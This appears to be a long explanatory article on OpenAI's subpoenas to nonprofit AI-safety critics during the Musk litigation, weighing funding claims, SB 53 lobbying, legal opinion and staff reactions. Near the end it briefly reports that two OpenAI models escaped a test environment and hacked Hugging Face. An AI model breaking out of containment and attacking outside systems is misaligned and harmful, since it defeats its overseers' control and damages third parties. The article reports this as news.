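Ekō is an unlikely secret ally of Musk, since it relies on small donors and has run campaigns against him. Small donations do not rule out a large one, but OpenAI would have needed to explain why Musk would fund an organisation that attacked him. His approach to Zuckerberg shows that he will work with an enemy when their interests coincide, but in that case there was a message to prove it.

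LASST denied that Musk backed it, and there is little other public evidence about its funding. The San Francisco Foundation denied any relationship with Musk, which would cover informal arrangements as well as donations. The denial did not cover Zuckerberg or Meta.

Everyone who made these denials had an interest in doing so. But the denials are specific enough that a single bank record or email could have disproved any of them, and OpenAI has not publicly produced such evidence.

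### What came out in 2026

In an April 2026 letter, shortly before the trial, Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "anti-competitive" and "improper" behaviour by Musk and his associates. He accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding, and cited a *New Yorker* report that Musk had hired investigators to find damaging information about Altman. California's attorney general said his office was reviewing the letter. Russell's article on the request, *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*, does not mention any of the subpoenaed nonprofits. If OpenAI had found that Musk was paying one of them, this would have been an obvious time to say so.

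The trial began in late April. Fortune (2026) reported that only two of Musk's claims remained by then, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Jared Birchall and Shivon Zilis, the two people OpenAI had named in its requests to Encode as acting for Musk, both testified. Lawyers asked Birchall about restrictions on Musk's donations to OpenAI. Altman told the jury that Musk had acted out of jealousy and was trying to beat OpenAI down while building a competitor. No link between Musk and the subpoenaed groups appears to have emerged.

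That is weaker evidence of innocence than it may seem, because the jury did not have to consider the groups. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, it found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not settle who funded Encode, or even whether OpenAI had broken a promise to run as a charity, which was the question Encode had written about.

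That trial did not cover OpenAI's counterclaims either, and there seems to have been no ruling on whether Musk's bid was a sham. The verdict did not completely end the case. In July the judge issued an order that could lead the court to consider Musk's antitrust claims over OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). Those claims give little reason to examine a nonprofit's donors.

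thezvi wrote that links between the groups and Musk or Meta "very clearly never existed". For the Future of Life Institute that is wrong, since Musk's past donations are a link, although an old one. For the others it is probably right about Musk, but nobody has done the search that would prove it. Encode kept its documents, and the court had postponed further evidence about the bid. Even a full search could have missed something. Musk's side told OpenAI that its discussions of the bid had been mainly oral, Reuters reported, and Zuckerberg had moved his own conversation with Musk off text after one message.

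Because Musk was a party to the lawsuit, OpenAI could also ask him for records of payments to its critics and question the people who managed his money. A donation would leave records with both the donor and the recipient. OpenAI had good reason to publicise any donation it found, but after more than a year of litigation it had not done so, which makes it unlikely that Musk was directly funding Encode or Midas. The lack of such a disclosure is weaker evidence against informal coordination, which need not involve payment, or against funding from donors with shares in other AI companies, whom Musk's records would not identify.

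## Were the subpoenas routine litigation or intimidation?

In his thread of 10 October 2025, which thezvi reproduced, Calvin wrote that people might have believed OpenAI was acting in good faith if it had only sent a subpoena to Encode's office about its funders and any contact with Musk. He objected to OpenAI also sending a deputy to his home and demanding his private messages about SB 53 while legislators were still debating the bill. He believed OpenAI was using its fight with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics and to imply that Musk was behind them all.

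The signing of SB 53 had freed Calvin to speak. He told Goldman he was also prompted by a LinkedIn post in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company "worked to improve" the bill. The post made Calvin laugh out loud. Even so, he used OpenAI's products, thought some of its safety research deserved "genuine praise", and said that many of its employees cared about doing good.

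Calvin's thread called the lawsuit "unrelated" and did not mention Encode's amicus brief, so someone who read only his posts would not have known that Encode had taken part in the case. He also mentioned Lehane's past clients, including Boeing and the Weinstein Company, and quoted a former campaign colleague of Lehane's who had told *The New Yorker* that "the goal was intimidation". That is evidence about Lehane's reputation, but nobody has shown that he was involved in the subpoenas.

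### Kwon's defence

Kwon replied the same day that there was "quite a lot more to the story". Relying heavily on the brief, he wrote that Encode had inserted itself into a live lawsuit and should have expected a subpoena. He called subpoenas a routine way to gather facts that did not assign fault or carry penalties. The brief was relevant, and a subpoena does not accuse anyone. But a court can hold a person who ignores one in contempt, so Calvin could not treat it as a voluntary request.

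Kwon's explanation of the deputy's visit, that the deputy was a part-time process server and there was a phone call beforehand, is plausible. If so, the visit is one of the least important details in the story, though it is the most vivid. His explanation does not show why OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin personally as well as Encode. There may have been an ordinary reason, since people at small organisations often text about work from their own phones, but Kwon did not give one.

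Kwon also called "all documents" standard language that lawyers negotiate down. Lawyers do often ask for too much at first, but that does not explain why OpenAI's lawyers asked about SB 53. Elsewhere in his reply, Kwon wrote that OpenAI had been asking "for some time" who was funding Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53, so its interest in the bill's backers was probably not a drafting slip. Funding for the SB 53 campaign might have fitted the pattern of harassment OpenAI alleged in its counterclaims, but only if it came from Musk.

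Kwon's case for subpoenaing Johnston was weaker, because Johnston had filed no brief. In a second post, Kwon wrote that several organisations, some "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring after Musk sued. Johnston answered that Midas was 19 months old and had once said that Musk's management of xAI made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison", Futurism reported. Midas was therefore founded in about March 2024, just after Musk's first lawsuit and some months before the federal one. Kwon was roughly right about the order of events, but it would be odd for Musk, who owns xAI, to use a group that thinks worse of xAI than of OpenAI as a front.

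The critics emphasized the timing. Calvin stressed that the subpoena came during the debate over SB 53. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to bury his group in paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to allow the restructuring. Both decisions were indeed imminent. But OpenAI had filed its counterclaims in April and faced a trial in March 2026, so its lawyers would have been collecting evidence that summer regardless of either decision. The content of their requests is better evidence of their motives than the timing.

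### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

Kwon wrote that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only offered comments on harmonising it with other standards. The main evidence on this point is a letter Lehane sent to Newsom on 11 August 2025, within about a week of the deputy's visit to Calvin. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to count either the European Union's code of practice or a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency as compliance with its own rules.

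OpenAI would have qualified almost immediately. According to Lehane, it had announced the previous week that it intended to sign the European code. It had also committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, on testing its models' capabilities in areas that matter for national security.

Lehane argued that federal agencies could run tests that no state could, because some require sensitive information and security expertise. That is a good reason for California not to run its own tests, but SB 53 was mainly about disclosure. A testing agreement with CAISI would not by itself require a company to publish a safety framework, report an incident to California or protect a whistleblower. The European route was easier to defend because the code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering.

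Calvin called the letter an attempt to "gut" the bill by waiving every requirement for any company that did any evaluation work with the federal government. This was slightly imprecise, because Lehane had specified a safety agreement and also offered the European alternative. But for OpenAI itself, the result would have been much as Calvin described.

Lehane did not mention SB 53 by name. In a public summary the next day, OpenAI (2025) presented the letter as a response to some 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that OpenAI blamed for making housing much harder to build. The company also asked the state to spare small developers, which could not absorb compliance costs as large firms could. The final law partly spares them, since its heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers.

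OpenAI had been much blunter a year earlier, when the subject line of *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its letter about the earlier AI safety bill, ended with the word "OPPOSE". Lehane's letter to Newsom has no such label, so Kwon's claim is defensible if "oppose" means taking a formal position against a bill. The claim is misleading in the ordinary sense of the word, because a company that asks to be excused from a bill's requirements is not neutral about them, and The Verge reported that OpenAI had publicly fought the legislation.

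Lehane's statement that OpenAI had worked to improve SB 53 is harder to check. He wrote that the final version gave "a clearer path" to harmonising state and federal standards. This is partly right, because the law allows the state to accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting safety incidents. But that provision is far narrower than the general exemption Lehane had requested, and in the passage Calvin quoted, Lehane did not identify any change that OpenAI had caused.

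### What lawyers thought

Michael Page, the former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, rejected Kwon's point about the amicus brief. He argued that filing it did not make Encode a party to the case or give it a party's obligations. Nonprofits submit such briefs on policy questions all the time, he wrote, and it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. He joked that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, must be about to receive a subpoena too, since she had filed a brief in the same case.

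Page was right that Encode was not a party to the case, but that only partly answers Kwon. Rule 45 allowed OpenAI to subpoena any non-party that held relevant documents, whether or not it had filed a brief. Encode's brief gave OpenAI a reason to notice the group, but it did not make Encode's emails about SB 53 any more relevant to Musk's bid.

Page was hardly neutral, having campaigned alongside several of the recipients, but he conceded more to OpenAI on relevance than some other critics did. He accepted that the counterclaims entitled the company to evidence from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, as long as its requests were narrow and well founded. He thought they were neither, because OpenAI had asked about bills, its own governance and every funder, and its only apparent ground for suspecting Musk's involvement was that the groups disliked the restructuring. All the groups Page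 listed had publicly criticised Musk. He concluded that the subpoenas were either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation, and that both amounted to a tax on criticism because lawyers are expensive.

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation also used the phrase "fishing expedition". She thought OpenAI wanted to learn the foundation's strategy on the restructuring, which is a different motive from intimidating it. A company could send the same request for either reason.

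James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, told The Verge it was "really hard" to see how even Musk's funding of the groups would be relevant to the case, especially when the supposed links were so speculative. That probably goes too far, since OpenAI had accused Musk of a coordinated campaign and secret funding could have been part of one. Grimmelmann's point about scale is more persuasive. He said such requests might suit a fight between "behemoths" such as X and OpenAI but were oppressive when aimed at nonprofits, and that giving so much information to such a powerful company would have a chilling effect. He compared the subpoenas to Musk's own lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised X.

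The lawyer Ray Seilie, who was more sympathetic to OpenAI, argued that a company bent on harassment would have used depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath, often for hours. This is a serious point, because a recipient can delay a document subpoena with a written objection, as Encode did, but usually has to go to court to avoid a deposition. None of the nonprofits appears to have reported a demand for a deposition, and OpenAI does not seem to have pressed Encode after it refused. OpenAI evidently did not use every means it had to make things difficult for the groups. But Johnston and Calvin could not have known in August that it would stop there, and by then they already needed lawyers.

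OpenAI did not ask a judge to order Encode to produce the documents, which fits neither explanation well. It presumably would have filed such a motion if it had badly needed the documents, and the motion would also have been a good way to wear Encode down if that had been its main aim.

### Were the lawyers out of control?

Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had covered cases like this for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way. He called the tactics "scorched-earth", a term the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought was extremely hyperbolic. Lee also offered the most innocent explanation of any critic, which was that OpenAI might have hired lawyers who are aggressive in every case and failed to supervise them, without any executive deciding to harass supporters of SB 53. He was not sure that this would be better.

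Some of the evidence is consistent with outside lawyers handling the subpoenas as routine litigation. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had checked with its outside law firm about the deputy who delivered a subpoena, which suggests that he had not known the details of the delivery. Lawyers working from a template could also have produced the sweeping request about OpenAI's governance. The questions about legislation are harder to explain this way. OpenAI asked Encode about SB 53 and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about SB 1047 and AB 501, so somebody had chosen which bills to ask each group about. An outside lawyer could have done that quickly using the groups' websites, but not by simply copying a template.

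Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, could have used Lee's explanation but instead defended the requests twice. In doing so, he publicly took responsibility for the questions about SB 53, whoever first decided to ask them. thezvi wrote that he would have made much less of the affair if Kwon had blamed overzealous lawyers and apologised.

### Responses from staff and researchers

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticized the subpoenas. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk, Goldman reported. He was speaking for himself and took no position on SB 53. He agreed with Kwon that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him using information that was already public. He feared that the company was becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one" through many small, borderline choices that nobody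 challenged.

Achiam compared the affair with an earlier crisis over nondisparagement agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had exposed agreements that threatened departing staff's equity to stop them from criticising the company. OpenAI admitted the mistake and corrected it, which reassured Achiam. He concluded that OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it ever even seemed to "put the little guy in our crosshairs". Kwon's posts compare unfavourably with OpenAI's earlier response because he admitted no mistake.

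Two people who had left OpenAI differed more in emphasis than in substance. Helen Toner, a former board member who took part in the failed 2023 attempt to remove Altman, praised some of the company's technical safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI knew about such tactics. If he was right, the subpoenas are weak evidence of what its staff think.

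Kwon had found it strange that a safety organisation would side with Musk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a researcher at MIT, replied that most people in AI safety were sceptical of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit, so Encode's position needed no special explanation. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, an OpenAI competitor, pointed out that Kwon had not explained why OpenAI wanted private messages about a bill to protect whistleblowers, including messages involving its own former employees. thezvi added that current employees had probably talked to Encode too. An employee who learned of the request might reasonably have decided not to write to Encode again.

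These critics were mostly people who already worried about AI safety or the restructuring. But Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who often disagrees with safety advocates, reached the same conclusion, saying that the text Kwon had published did not support Kwon's account. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, argued that OpenAI should meet a higher standard than other litigants because it would soon have "fleets" of AI agents able to do legal work. That would put a nonprofit that already struggles to pay one lawyer at a much greater disadvantage.

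### Few officials spoke

Elected officials seem to have said very little, and no statement by Wiener, a member of Congress or either attorney general became prominent in the debate. SB 53 was already law when Calvin published his thread, so legislators had no vote left to defend. The attorneys general were still reviewing OpenAI's restructuring and may not have wanted to comment on the company during the review.

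Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, had separately questioned the motives of some AI safety advocates that week. Safety groups told Zeff that the allegations from Sacks and OpenAI were Silicon Valley's latest attempt to intimidate its critics.

Bell called the subpoenas "a bit of a distraction technique" and worried that they were drawing attention away from the restructuring. Her foundation wanted the attorney general to make sure that OpenAI's charitable assets stayed under independent control. OpenAI completed the restructuring before the end of October.

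### The episode in 2026

Critics still cited the subpoenas long after OpenAI had stopped pursuing Encode's documents. In spring 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, Altman wrote that he welcomed "good-faith criticism and debate" and that the democratic process should remain more powerful than companies. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, condemned the attack but doubted Altman's commitment to democratic control. One of its examples of OpenAI fighting regulation was that the company had "sent a sheriff" to the home of an SB 53 advocate.

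By then, the story had become less accurate. The visitor was a deputy delivering legal papers. A Futurism headline exaggerated further, saying that OpenAI representatives were visiting critics' houses "with threats and demands". The papers did make demands, but neither Calvin nor Johnston has said that the people who delivered them made any threats.

OpenAI's position on SB 53 also changed. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company publicly supported the law and asked California to extend it. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI.

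Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to afford them. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier about the cost of compliance for small firms. Its new position makes it harder to portray the company as an enemy of all regulation, but doesn't show how it treats people who campaign for rules it dislikes. OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn Kwon's defence of the subpoenas or promised to treat nonprofit critics differently in future lawsuits.
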